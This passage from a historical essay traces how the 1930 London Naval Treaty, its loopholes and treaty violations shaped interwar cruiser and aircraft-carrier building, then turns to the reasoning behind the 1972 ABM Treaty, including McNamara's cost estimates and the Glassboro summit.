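The formula never became part of a treaty. The Americans kept their values secret from the British, and Braisted notes that Jones himself once dismissed the idea as camouflage. But the formula gave both governments a reason to start talking again. By September 1929 Britain had come down from seventy cruisers to fifty, totalling 339,000 tons and including fifteen heavy cruisers. Britain would accept eighteen American heavy cruisers, but the General Board wanted at least twenty-one.

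Those three ships mattered because Japan wanted a fleet in proportion to America's. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* records that the Japanese cabinet resolved on 26 November 1929 to demand 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers and in all smaller warships together. It also wanted 78,000 tons of submarines. Seventy per cent of eighteen cruisers is about thirteen, but 70 per cent of twenty-one is almost fifteen, as many as Britain would have for the whole world. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, warned that Australia and New Zealand could not accept such a Japanese force. The American delegation agreed to eighteen over Jones's objections.

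NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* contains the full text of the treaty signed on 22 April 1930. France and Italy did not accept the new limits on smaller ships. The other three powers agreed to reach the following totals, in tons, by 31 December 1936.

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
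| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60% |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Dividing cruisers by type settled the Geneva dispute by giving each navy more of the type it preferred. Japan's heavy-cruiser allowance equalled the declared weight of its existing programme, four ships of 7,100 tons and eight of 10,000, so it could keep all twelve but not add any.

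Japan's limit of 60 per cent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage was also less severe than it looked. The treaty allowed the United States to complete fifteen of its eighteen heavy cruisers by 1935, but the other three could not be ready before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively, and the treaty ended in 1936. Japan would therefore have 72 per cent of the American tonnage until the sixteenth ship was ready, and 68 per cent from then until the treaty ended. Japan's real loss was in submarines, where it received a third less than it had asked for.

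This treaty closed several gaps in the Washington treaty. Destroyers could not exceed 1,850 tons or carry guns larger than 5.1 inches, so no navy could build a small cruiser and count it as a destroyer. The Americans also exchanged notes with Japan and Britain to confirm that a navy could replace an old light cruiser only with another light cruiser. Because France and Italy remained free to build, any of the three parties could exceed its own limits if construction by a country outside those limits threatened its security, and the other two could then build in proportion.

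The treaty still left two openings. It divided cruisers by gun size but allowed light cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, as Naval Gazing (2019) notes. It also exempted warships of 600 tons or less from any limit, whatever their speed or weapons, while ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they were slow, lightly armed and without torpedoes.

### Fifteen guns on a light cruiser

Japan had no room for another heavy cruiser, so in 1931 it began the Mogami, a light cruiser nearly as large as a heavy one. The ship had a declared weight of 8,500 tons and carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets. Earlier Japanese light cruisers had carried seven guns or fewer. Japan built four ships of the Mogami class.

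The United States replied with the Brooklyn class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns on about 10,000 tons. Its ten Omaha-class ships took up 70,500 tons of its light-cruiser allowance and left 73,000, enough for the seven ships of the maximum size that it ordered. Britain had been building cruisers of 5,000 to 7,000 tons, which suited its need for many ships, but it felt obliged to design the Southampton class, with twelve 6-inch guns on 9,100 tons. As under the Washington Treaty, the largest ship the category allowed became the one to match, even for a navy that would have preferred smaller ships.

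Some American specialists saw merit in the large light cruiser before anyone knew about the Mogami, and the negotiators knew that the treaty would allow it, so the American case was not simply a way around the treaty. During the London conference, Senator Reed, one of the American delegates, asked Jones whether he would prefer an 8-inch cruiser or a 9,000-ton ship with 6-inch guns. Jones chose the 8-inch ship but wanted to keep both options open. Van Keuren's criticism of the treaty cruiser pointed towards the bigger ship with smaller guns.

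Japan designed the turrets of its Mogami-class light cruisers so that it could later replace each set of three 6.1-inch guns with two 8-inch guns. It did this on all four ships in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had lapsed, so the conversion itself broke no rule. Japan also began the Tone and the Chikuma as light cruisers but finished them with 8-inch guns. These six ships raised its number of heavy cruisers from twelve to eighteen, as many as the United States had when the two countries went to war in December 1941.

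The converted ships show how a state can prepare to leave a treaty while still a party to it. Building a heavy cruiser took three years or more, but changing the turrets on a finished hull took far less. Other governments could count the guns correctly each year and still underestimate how quickly Japan could have eighteen heavy cruisers.

### The torpedo boats under 600 tons

The Japanese naval staff also wanted more destroyers than the treaty allowed. According to the Failure Knowledge Database's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, the navy cancelled a planned 1,000-ton destroyer for coastal waters because it would have used up limited tonnage. The navy replaced it with the Chidori class, a torpedo boat small enough to fall under the exemption.

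The staff still wanted most of a destroyer's abilities. It asked for a speed of 30 knots, a range of 3,000 miles, three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. Designers used light alloys and welding to keep the planned weight to 527 tons. The heavy guns sat high on a small hull. When the yard weighed the first boat after her launch in 1933, she was 30 tons heavier than planned and her centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. On trials, she rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots. The builders fitted bulges to her sides, and the navy then accepted her.

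The third boat, the Tomozuru, joined the fleet in February 1934. In the early hours of 12 March she was exercising off Sasebo with two other ships of her class and a light cruiser when the weather worsened and the commander called off the exercise. On the way back, waves struck her from behind at almost the same rhythm as her natural roll. She capsized, and a hundred men died. Searchers found the hull still afloat that afternoon and towed it into port, where rescuers brought out thirteen survivors. Three more had escaped on their own.

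The official inquiry blamed the boat's lack of stability. The navy then reviewed the stability of all its ships and spent 1934 and 1935 altering them, usually by removing weight from high up. The Failure Knowledge Database links the disaster to severe demands for more fighting power per ship under the naval treaties. That link seems right for the Tomozuru, whose size is hard to explain without the 600-ton exemption.

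But Japan had been overloading small hulls since before the London treaty. In September 1935 a typhoon broke the bows off two large "Special"-type destroyers, and investigators blamed weak hulls, as another Failure Knowledge Database case study describes. Japan had designed these ships in the 1920s, when no treaty limited total destroyer tonnage. The gap in the treaty did not contribute to their weakness, but the battleship ratio may have, because it gave the navy a reason to make every smaller ship individually superior.

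The exemption diverted very little tonnage. Japan completed four Chidori-class boats with a combined design weight of about 2,100 tons, equal to 2 per cent of its destroyer allowance. The exemption brought little military gain and led to many deaths, a worse result than that of most other gaps in the treaties.

### Overweight ships

Diversion meant building ships that were still legal, such as light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns or any number of torpedo boats under 600 tons, whereas a cruiser that weighed more than 10,000 tons broke a limit.

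Japan committed the worst violations. Hoffman says Japan understated the weight of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. The Myoko class was about 1,000 tons over the limit when new, and Naval Gazing considers the Mogami class probably the most flagrant violation. Japan declared the Mogamis at 8,500 tons, but they weighed more than 11,000 after it strengthened their hulls. Italy's Zara class also exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by well over 1,000 tons.

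Some excess weight was accidental, since designers estimated the weight of thousands of parts years before a yard assembled them. The Chidori's builders, for example, had no reason to want 30 extra tons. A government that discovered such an error could correct it, report it or keep quiet, and Japan kept quiet. An exact definition of a cruiser could not have prevented this without inspections.

Hoffman argues that the extra weight gave Japan no important advantage. It did not increase the number of Japanese ships, and he attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal in 1942 to better tactics, training and torpedoes. He is right about the numbers, but his explanation of the victories is harder to test, because a ship that can carry more armour and fuel may survive damage or reach a battle when a lighter one would not. The Mogami class shows that violation and diversion could occur in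 the same ships. Their guns were legal but they were overweight, and Japan converted them once no limit remained.

### How much of the cruiser race the treaty caused

Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the Washington treaty shifted competition from battleships into cruisers and other ships. He quotes Asada's judgement that Japan intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships, and the British naval historian Stephen Roskill's judgement that the conference ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers. The cruisers that were built are consistent with both judgements. But Costlow also argues, much as Berkowitz did, that the leading powers were ready in 1921 to cut back anyway. If so, the treaty itself freed less battleship money for cruisers.

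Navies needed new cruisers anyway. The London treaty counted a cruiser begun before 1920 as over-age sixteen years after completion, so ships finished before the war were due for replacement between the early 1920s and 1930. The United States had almost no modern cruisers except the Omahas. Weapons and Warfare describes the French fleet of 1918 as fit only for the scrapyard. France asked for twenty-one treaty cruisers but built seven because it lacked the money and shipyards for more. Britain had many recent cruisers, so it had less need to replace them, but its first Labour government ordered five County-class ships in 1924, partly to give shipyard workers jobs.

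The spending figures support the same conclusion. In 1927 Time put the price of a heavy cruiser at about $10 million, or roughly £2 million. At that price Britain's fifteen would have cost about £30 million, spread over several years, while the four giant ships it gave up in 1921 would have cost £40 million. There is little sign that the United States moved battleship money into cruisers before 1929. Hoffman reports that naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level after the treaty and stayed near there until 1934. He concludes that economy and pacifism limited the American and British navies, which would have been no bigger without treaties.

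The effect on the size of each ship was much greater. The Furutaka and Hawkins classes show that cruisers would have had guns of about 8 inches even without the treaty, but Japan planned its ships at 7,100 tons. Japan's next design after the treaty was 10,000 tons, and within five years all five navies were building cruisers of that size, although they had very different needs. Shared technology alone would hardly have led a navy that wanted seventy cheap ships and one that wanted long range to build ships of the same weight. The treaty set a maximum, and each navy expected the others to build up to it.

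The treaty probably caused most of the growth in the size of cruisers but much less of the growth in their number. The evidence is strongest after 1930, when Japan built cruisers with triple 6.1-inch turrets that it already planned to replace with 8-inch ones. No navy would have done this unless a treaty restricted its choice.

The London limits, by contrast, restrained the race for several years. The United States cut its planned heavy cruisers from 23 to 18, and Japan began no new ones. Braisted thinks the treaty helped the American navy mainly by checking Japanese building and giving the United States time to catch up. Hoffman also credits it with holding Japan back. The parties shifted some of their effort to large light cruisers, but a fixed total tonnage kept them from building these without limit, as they had built heavy cruisers in the 1920s.

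### Japan's withdrawal

The treaty's Japanese opponents disliked it largely because of that restraint. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, had fought it as a threat to national defence and prestige. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had forced the treaty through. Hamaguchi died the following year. Officers who agreed with Kato gradually took over the navy's senior posts and demanded equality with Britain and the United States instead of a better ratio.

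They also judged that the Americans would not compete. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) explains that these officers thought America's economic strength would matter little if its politicians would not spend money on the navy. The United States had given them some reason to think so by building fewer ships than the treaties allowed.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new naval conference in London. Britain, France and the United States then signed a treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but not their numbers. It suspended the building of heavy cruisers and cut the maximum weight of new light cruisers to 8,000 tons, which would have stopped the building of large light cruisers if Japan had joined. The Washington treaty and the London limits on ship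 numbers both lapsed on 31 December 1936.

The ships that navies built next are evidence of the limits' effects. Japan laid down the Yamato, the largest battleship in history, in 1937 and began three more hulls of the class by 1940. It began no new heavy cruisers until 1942. One would expect this if heavy cruisers had partly been substitutes for battleships, although Japan also had less need of new ones because it was converting the Mogamis. The first heavy cruisers that the United States designed without a weight limit, the Baltimore class, carried nine 8-inch guns, no more than most of its treaty cruisers, but weighed over 13,000 tons. The 10,000-ton limit had led navies to build cruisers up to that size in the 1920s, and by the 1930s it was also keeping them from building larger ones.

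## Aircraft carriers: growth inside a generous limit

The Washington treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers, though it did not limit the number of cruisers. Popular accounts often leave out the carrier cap. For example, an essay from the Texas Public Policy Foundation argues that the treaty pushed navies into building carriers by restricting battleships, but never mentions that it restricted carriers too. The omission is understandable because the limits were so high that no navy reached them in the 1920s.

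In early 1922 the United States had one carrier, the Langley, a converted coal ship of about 11,500 tons, and a treaty allowance of 135,000 tons. Japan, with an allowance of 81,000 tons, was finishing the Hosho, which Kowner's *Passing the Baton* describes as the first purpose-built carrier to enter service. *The Ingenuity of Imperial Japanese Aircraft Carriers* lists her at just under 8,000 tons, with about twenty aircraft. Britain had four carriers built or under construction, which used about 70,000 tons of its 135,000-ton allowance. The treaty made all three navies scrap capital ships, but its carrier limits let Britain nearly double its carrier tonnage and the other two increase theirs more than tenfold.

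The treaty also classed these early carriers as experimental and let navies replace them at any age, so a navy did not have to keep a flawed ship if its government would pay for a new one.

### The hulls that became carriers

The treaty let each power convert two condemned capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, "in order to effect economy." These carriers could have no more than eight guns larger than 6 inches, which kept a navy from building a battleship with a flight deck and classing it as a carrier.

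The United States chose to convert two unfinished battlecruisers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, but its designers could not make good carriers out of them on 33,000 tons. The Americans decided that the 3,000 tons of extra protection allowed in refits also applied to the conversions, which was a generous reading, since neither ship was finished. Naval Gazing reports that the navy listed the two ships at 33,000 tons for almost their whole careers, although they weighed 36,000.

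The conversions did not save much money either. According to Alvey's *Fleet Carrier in Name or Fact* (2023), the ships entered service at the end of 1927 and cost more than $40 million each, over twice what Congress had first authorised. The navy could have bought about four heavy cruisers for the price of one carrier.

Japan chose to convert the battlecruisers Akagi and Amagi. On 1 September 1923 the Great Kanto earthquake wrecked the Amagi's hull on the slipway at Yokosuka, so the navy instead converted the Kaga, a slower battleship that was waiting to be scrapped. Japan declared both carriers at 26,900 tons, just under the normal maximum of 27,000. Rebuilding the Kaga in 1934 and 1935 raised its weight to about 38,000 tons while the limits still applied. Britain converted two light battlecruisers, the Courageous and the Glorious, and France converted one battleship.

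### How the United States divided 69,000 tons

The Lexington and the Saratoga took up 66,000 tons of the American allowance, which left 69,000. In 1927 the General Board recommended building one carrier of 13,800 tons a year for five years. MacDonald recounts in *Carriers from the Keel* that five such ships would use exactly the remaining tonnage.

There were also operational arguments for small ships. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, thought British and Japanese experience showed that small carriers could keep more aircraft in operation than the same tonnage of large ones. The first of the new ships eventually carried 75 aircraft, so five would have carried 375. Two more ships like the Lexington would have used almost as much tonnage but carried perhaps 160 to 180. The fleet's commander also complained in 1927 that he had no carrier to accompany the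 battleships, whose gunners needed aircraft to report where their shells fell.

Congress authorised only one ship, the Ranger, in February 1929. The president suspended work on it a year later because of the London naval conference. When the navy invited bids, even the lowest was about $2 million over budget, so the designers gave up the catapults, the torpedoes and a planned extra lift for aircraft. The Ranger joined the fleet in June 1934 at 14,500 tons.

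Before the Ranger was launched, the General Board had already changed its mind and decided that an effective carrier needed at least 20,000 tons. An internal memorandum of May 1931 listed the improvements a new design should have over the Ranger: a speed of 32.5 knots instead of about 29, better protection against torpedoes, and an armoured deck over the engines, magazines and aircraft fuel. The navy therefore learned the drawbacks of small carriers from design work and from operating its two big ones, before the Ranger went to sea.

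The next two ships, the Yorktown and the Enterprise, weighed 19,800 tons each. The American account then stood as follows.

| | Tons | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|
| Total allowance | | 135,000 |
| Lexington and Saratoga, as counted | 66,000 | 69,000 |
| Ranger | 14,500 | 54,500 |
| Yorktown and Enterprise | 39,600 | 14,900 |
| Wasp | 14,700 | 200 |

The navy designed the Wasp to fit the remaining tonnage, which meant returning to a size that the Board had rejected. This is the clearest case of the American carrier limit determining what kind of ship the navy built.

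The navy may have benefited when Congress refused to pay for five carriers of the Ranger design. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, calls the design unsatisfactory and suggests that building five could have left the navy stuck with the wrong ships. They would also have used up its treaty tonnage, leaving none for the Yorktown and the Enterprise.

But historians may have exaggerated the Ranger's faults. Many of them say that the navy thought her unfit to fight in the Pacific, where she never saw combat. Alvey traces much of the case for the navy's early dissatisfaction to a single letter from 1931, which historians repeatedly cite without its context. The Wasp was no faster and no better protected, yet she fought in the Pacific. In 1945 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded there, ordered that the Ranger be ready for emergency combat. The Board's preference for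 larger carriers is well documented, but it doesn't show that the Board thought a small one useless.

### The Ryujo and the carriers that did not count

Japan had much less tonnage left. After the Akagi and the Kaga, it had 27,200 tons, enough for one more large carrier. But carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count toward the limit, and Japan designed its next one, the Ryujo, to weigh about 8,000. She had a single hangar for about 24 aircraft and almost no armour. The 1922 rules treated her like a cruiser or destroyer, so Japan could have built as many ships like her as it could afford.

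Work on the Ryujo began in November 1929. Five months later the London treaty closed the gap by redefining a carrier as any surface warship designed only to carry and operate aircraft, "whatever its displacement". All five powers, including France and Italy, accepted this article. The Ryujo and the small Hosho now both counted towards Japan's 81,000 tons.

The Japanese navy then doubled the Ryujo's planned air group to 48 by adding a second hangar above the first, presumably to get more from a ship that now used up scarce tonnage. The resulting ship was tall, narrow and unstable. After the torpedo boat Tomozuru capsized in 1934, the navy removed some of the Ryujo's guns, widened her hull and added ballast, which brought her to more than 10,000 tons. Japan got only one poor carrier from the exemption, because the other powers closed it before the Ryujo was finished.

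Japan now had about 12,000 tons left, or about 20,000 if it scrapped the Hosho. It planned two carriers of roughly 10,000 tons each, the Soryu and the Hiryu, but they entered service at about 16,000 and 17,000 tons, after the limits had lapsed. Between 1933 and 1935 Japan also began three fast submarine tenders that shipyards could quickly turn into carriers, and all three became carriers between 1940 and 1942. With these ships, as with the turrets of the Mogami class, Japan prepared for the end of the treaties while they were still in force.

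The London treaty created another loophole by letting a navy put landing decks on up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage without the ships counting as carriers. For the United States, that came to about 81,000 tons, or eight ships of 10,000 tons. The General Board spent years on designs for a "flying-deck cruiser" with guns at the front and a short flight deck behind them, but the navy never built one.

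### Whether the treaty created the carrier fleets

The converted hulls are the best evidence that the treaty sped up carrier development. Without it, the United States would have finished the Lexington and the Saratoga as battlecruisers. Britain had sent the Americans the plans of the Hermes, its first purpose-built carrier, in 1917, and van Tol doubts that an American design would have departed far from them. The Hermes displaced less than 11,000 tons. The treaty therefore probably gave the American navy two very large, fast carriers years before it would have chosen to build ships like them. The fleet used them in several roles in exercises from 1929 to 1931 and applied what it learned directly to its wartime carriers.

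It is harder to show that money saved on battleships went into carriers. Van Tol thinks that an unrestrained battleship race might have crowded carriers out, which is plausible. But Congress kept most of the savings and authorised only one new carrier between the treaty and 1933. Van Tol also blames the treaty for leaving too few carriers for experiments, yet finds no compelling evidence that the United States would have built more without it. The second point is stronger, because the shortage came from budgets. The Americans used less than half of their carrier allowance until the Ranger was under construction.

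The historian John Kuehn, interviewed about his book on the General Board in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Agents of Innovation* (2009), gives the treaty's freeze on Pacific fortifications a larger role. American plans for a war with Japan required the fleet to cross the Pacific and retake the Philippines. Kuehn argues that because the treaty ruled out new bases on the way, the navy designed a fleet that needed hardly any bases on land. Documents from the time support his argument. In 1922 the Board wrote a naval policy explicitly based on the treaty and distributed it throughout the fleet. A U.S. Naval Institute history of the treaties reports that in 1925 the head of the navy, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended more carrier aviation, longer-range submarines and modernised battleships to make up for the lost bases.

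This shows that officers planned around the freeze, but it is stronger evidence about the fleet as a whole than about carriers. Kuehn's example from aviation is the flying-deck cruiser, which the navy never built, and his other cases are floating dry docks and the rebuilding of old battleships. The argument also holds only if the United States would otherwise have fortified Guam and the Philippines. Congress was slow to pay for cruisers and might well have refused to pay for bases, in which case the fleet would have faced the same long crossing without any treaty.

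Much of carrier aviation was under way before the conference met. Lieutenant Commander Henry Mustin, who ran the American navy's flying school from 1915 to 1917, was already describing aircraft launched from ships as a way to attack fleets and land targets. The navy set up its Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921. In the 1920s, it was mostly the aircraft that held carriers back. Van Tol notes that naval aircraft could not carry bombs able to sink a large warship, and that a torpedo attack on a well-armed ship was close to suicidal. Better engines and airframes gradually solved these problems, and many of the advances came from commercial aviation, which no arms treaty limited.

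Britain offers the best test, because it had the same carrier allowance as the United States, the same pause in battleship building and the same right to convert hulls. It began with more carriers than anyone and had fallen behind by 1939. Van Tol bases his explanation on a study by Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles. After the First World War the Royal Air Force controlled all British military aircraft, including those on ships, and most of the navy's experienced pilots had moved to it. The air force cared mainly about strategic bombing and opposed larger air groups on carriers. The navy could have replaced its four early carriers at any time under the experimental clause, but it had no money. Those ships carried few aircraft, and the navy learned the wrong lessons from operating them.

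The American navy kept its own pilots and could test ideas in war games at the Naval War College. These games suggested that a carrier force's strength depended mainly on how many aircraft it could have in the air at once. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had run some of this work, took command of the carrier squadrons in 1925 and used the Langley to find ways of launching and landing more aircraft. The Japanese navy also built up its own aviation department and a career path for pilots. Tsukamoto (2016), in *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period*, argues that technology and outside pressures initially drove Japan's carrier development, but that organisation was the critical factor after that.

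The treaty applied to all three navies, so it cannot explain why they turned out so differently. It may still have pushed all of them towards carriers to some extent, but their differences show that it was not enough by itself to produce a strong carrier force.

The dates when the ships were begun help show how far the treaty's influence reached. The following carriers were in service with the two Pacific navies in December 1941, excluding smaller Japanese conversions from other types of ship.

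| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from capital ships | Lexington, Saratoga | Akagi, Kaga |
| Begun as carriers before the limits ended | Ranger, Yorktown, Enterprise, Wasp | Hosho, Ryujo, Soryu, Hiryu |
| Begun as carriers after the limits ended | Hornet | Shokaku, Zuikaku |

The treaties clearly shaped most of the ships in service at the start of the Pacific war, but not most of those in service at its end. By then, American yards had built seventeen more large carriers, eight light ones and seventy-seven small escort carriers (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*, 2011). The navy ordered all of these after the limits had lapsed, and nearly all because of the war. The large ones, of the Essex class, weighed about 27,000 tons, almost exactly the normal maximum set in 1922, so the limit on the size of each carrier had evidently not constrained American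 designers.

The treaty probably decided which large hulls the first big carriers used, and it influenced the size of the Wasp and the Ryujo. It had much less effect on whether navies adopted carriers. All three navies had begun to do so before 1922, and the aircraft would have improved without the treaty.

### How carriers overtook battleships

When negotiators limited aircraft carriers in 1922, carriers mostly supported battleships. Their aircraft scouted for the fleet and corrected its gunfire. In the early 1920s the General Board warned against relying on "mere theories as to the future development of new and untried weapons", which was sensible given the aircraft of the time.

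Some officers did foresee the carrier's importance, including Admiral William Sims, a former president of the Naval War College, who said in 1925 that "the fast carrier is the capital ship of the future". But air power enthusiasts had also credited aircraft with much that they could not yet do, and a government in 1922 could not reliably tell which forecasts were right. The drafters allowed for some uncertainty in Article XXI, which called for a conference after about eight years to consider technical developments. When the powers met in London in 1930, they closed the small-carrier gap but left the carrier totals unchanged. Even in 1939 all three navies underestimated what aircraft would do at sea, the British most and the Japanese least, according to Geoffrey Till's chapter in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996).

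On 7 December 1941 Japan sent 350 aircraft from six carriers against Pearl Harbor and disabled most of the battleships of the American Pacific Fleet. In December 1942 an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1942) said that the battleship had practically lost its role as the weapon that won naval battles. The change was less sudden than this suggests. *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (The Diplomat, 2020) questions the familiar story of a stunning reversal. In *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*, Hone (2013) argues that the American navy could not simply put carriers in the battleships' place, because it first had to work out new ways of fighting.

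In the earlier example of a budget of 100, the new weapon was a fixed number of times as dangerous as the old one. For carriers, that number probably rose from well below one in 1922, when a carrier could hardly hurt a battleship, to well above one by 1941. An estimate made at the signing could have been right for that year and badly wrong by the end of the treaty.

Carriers also made a surprise first strike more attractive than battleships had, so by that test the navies had moved to a more dangerous weapon. A battleship had to come within about twenty miles of its target, while carrier aircraft could attack from two hundred miles away. A carrier was easy to put out of action, since a few bombs could wreck its flight deck. The war games of the early 1920s had already suggested that a fleet should strike first and aim for the enemy's carriers.

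Even so, the generous limit would have constrained Japan if it had lasted. The six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor weighed about 160,000 tons in all, twice the limit Japan had accepted in 1922.

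## The ABM Treaty of 1972: why two rivals banned most missile defence

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities within hours, and neither could prevent it. Both relied on deterrence, the threat that whoever attacked first would suffer a ruinous reply from the weapons that survived. In 1972 they gave up nearly all anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptor missiles at incoming warheads, but kept thousands of offensive weapons. This seems an odd choice for two governments that feared attack.

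### How a shield can encourage a first strike

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and believes no victory could justify 100 warheads landing on its cities. A surprise attack would destroy half the victim's warheads. The victim would fire back the other 500, so neither side attacks.

Now one side builds a defence that can stop 450 warheads. If its rival attacks first with all 1,000, 550 get through and the defence has made little difference. If the side with the defence attacks first, the rival has only 500 warheads left to fire back, and 50 land, fewer than the number that used to deter the attack. The defence therefore helps a country far more if it strikes first than if it waits. In a crisis, the rival has a reason to fire early, before it loses half its warheads.

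The rival can also build more missiles. Adding 100 warheads is enough to overcome a defence able to stop 450. With 1,100 warheads in total, 550 survive a surprise attack and 100 of those land, which is enough to deter again.

Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, applied this argument to real forces in late 1966. His top-secret *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* examined two versions of a proposed American system called Nike-X. Both would provide a thin defence of the whole country, with close defence of 25 cities in the lighter version and 50 in the heavier. He projected American deaths in an all-out war in 1976 if the Soviets did not respond to the defence, and if they responded by adding 200 missiles against the lighter system or 650 against the heavier.

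| American defence | Cost to build | Deaths if the Soviet Union strikes first: no response / response | Deaths if the United States strikes first: no response / response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | 80 million |
| 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million / 90 million | 15 million / 75 million |
| 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million / 75 million | 5 million / 70 million |

McNamara expected Soviet planners to base the number of missiles they needed on the possibility of an American first strike. If they did not respond to the heavier system, it would cut American deaths in such a war from 80 million to 5 million. He thought it virtually certain that they would respond. The United States would then have spent $19.4 billion and would still lose at least 70 million people.

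### Warheads against interceptors

The Soviet Union had already begun to build a defence. American intelligence counted six groups of launchers under construction in a ring about 45 nautical miles from the centre of Moscow. Each group had 16 launchers for a large interceptor known in the West as Galosh, making 96 in all. McNamara estimated that each missile on its launcher cost $15 million or more, because every group needed its own radars.

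Radars took up most of the American budget too. In the lighter Nike-X plan, 2,300 interceptors would cost $2.4 billion and the radars $6.5 billion. Another $1 billion would go to the Atomic Energy Commission for the interceptors' nuclear warheads. Altogether, the system would cost about $4.3 million per interceptor.

A defender also has to protect every target, while an attacker can choose where to strike. If 50 cities have 20 interceptors each and every interceptor destroys one warhead, an attacker needs 21 warheads to hit any one city. If the attacker buys ten more, it can send them all to the same city. The defender doesn't know which one, so it must add ten interceptors at each city, or 500 in total. Real interceptors also miss. An earlier American plan, Nike-Zeus, called for firing three at each incoming missile.

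Nike-X eased this problem by combining two interceptors. The Spartan, with a range of more than 400 nautical miles, could help defend many cities from one site. But it had to intercept warheads in space, where light decoys travel alongside them. The Sprint launched after the atmosphere had separated out the simpler decoys, and climbed to 80,000 feet in ten seconds. It could protect only the area within about 25 miles of its launch site. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, including those of the defender's own interceptors, could blind the radars that both missiles depended on.

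The more damage an attacker thought it had to threaten, the smaller its cost advantage. By McNamara's estimate, if Soviet leaders believed that 22 million American deaths would deter an attack, they could offset an American defence by spending $1 for every $4 the United States spent. At 44 million deaths the two sides would spend equally, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend $1.67 for each American dollar. Likewise, in the example of 1,000 warheads, a state that needs 100 to land must add 100 to its arsenal, but a state that wants 500 to land, as many as before the shield, must add 900.

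So even McNamara's figures don't show that offence was always cheaper. But he warned that estimates for such systems were usually 50 to 100 per cent too low. If the American cost doubled and the Soviet cost did not, the Soviet Union would spend only 83 cents per American dollar even at 66 million deaths. His calculations also assumed that the interceptors worked well, which favoured the defence.

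The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, disagreed with McNamara, arguing that saving some lives and protecting part of the American retaliatory force would justify the expense, according to the State Department's summary of the dispute. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* recounts that other supporters of missile defence thought the Soviet Union could not afford the race he predicted. Time's *The ABM* mentions experts who disputed that an attacker could always offset a defence cheaply. These were reasonable objections to McNamara's certainty about the Soviet response, though few people in the government believed that any available system could stop an all-out attack.

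America's response to the Moscow ring supports McNamara. The United States developed missiles with several warheads and aimed more of its existing missiles at the defences. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that American planners assigned about a tenth of their intercontinental missiles to destroying ABM sites. With 1,000 Minuteman missiles in service, that was roughly 100, or about one for each planned launcher around Moscow. Many would probably have exploded close to the city the system was meant to protect.

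### Kosygin's reply at Glassboro

President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967 and asked McNamara to make his case over lunch. According to Read's summary in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin blamed tension on the growth of offensive weapons "beyond reason" rather than on ABM systems. He asked what mankind could gain from banning ABM systems while the development of other weapons continued, and would consider limits only if they covered both offence and defence.

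McNamara replied that he had proposed limiting both offensive and defensive weapons. But that afternoon Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, which Kosygin called a commercial approach. Two days later Kosygin again complained that the Americans wanted to discuss only defences, and he doubted that any arms talks could succeed while the Vietnam War continued.

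Some of this was misunderstanding. According to a conversation record published by the National Security Archive (1967), the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, said in August that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately. Dobrynin thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had not finished when the lunch ended. He also indicated that the Soviet government had debated the problem at length and that its military opposed an agreement.

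Kosygin's objection was still serious. A weapon that destroys warheads naturally seems less threatening than one that destroys cities, and McNamara's reasoning worked only if Soviet leaders feared an American first strike and responded as he predicted. McNamara had reason to doubt that they thought about defence as he did, because for more than a decade the Soviet Union had spent much more than the United States on air defence, even though American commanders believed that about 85 per cent of their bombers would get through. Kosygin had also identified the problem of diversion. A treaty covering only defences would leave both countries free to race in missiles.

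By 1971 the two governments had almost exchanged positions. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on ABM systems alone, and the United States insisted on limiting offensive weapons too. The Soviet government's reasons are uncertain, but it had probably lost confidence in its own system. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) includes a CIA study from August 1970, which found that the Soviet Union had considerably cut back its plans to defend Moscow against missiles. The analysts thought it had probably recognised that a determined attacker could overwhelm or exhaust the interceptors.

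### Sentinel, Safeguard and the bargain over sites

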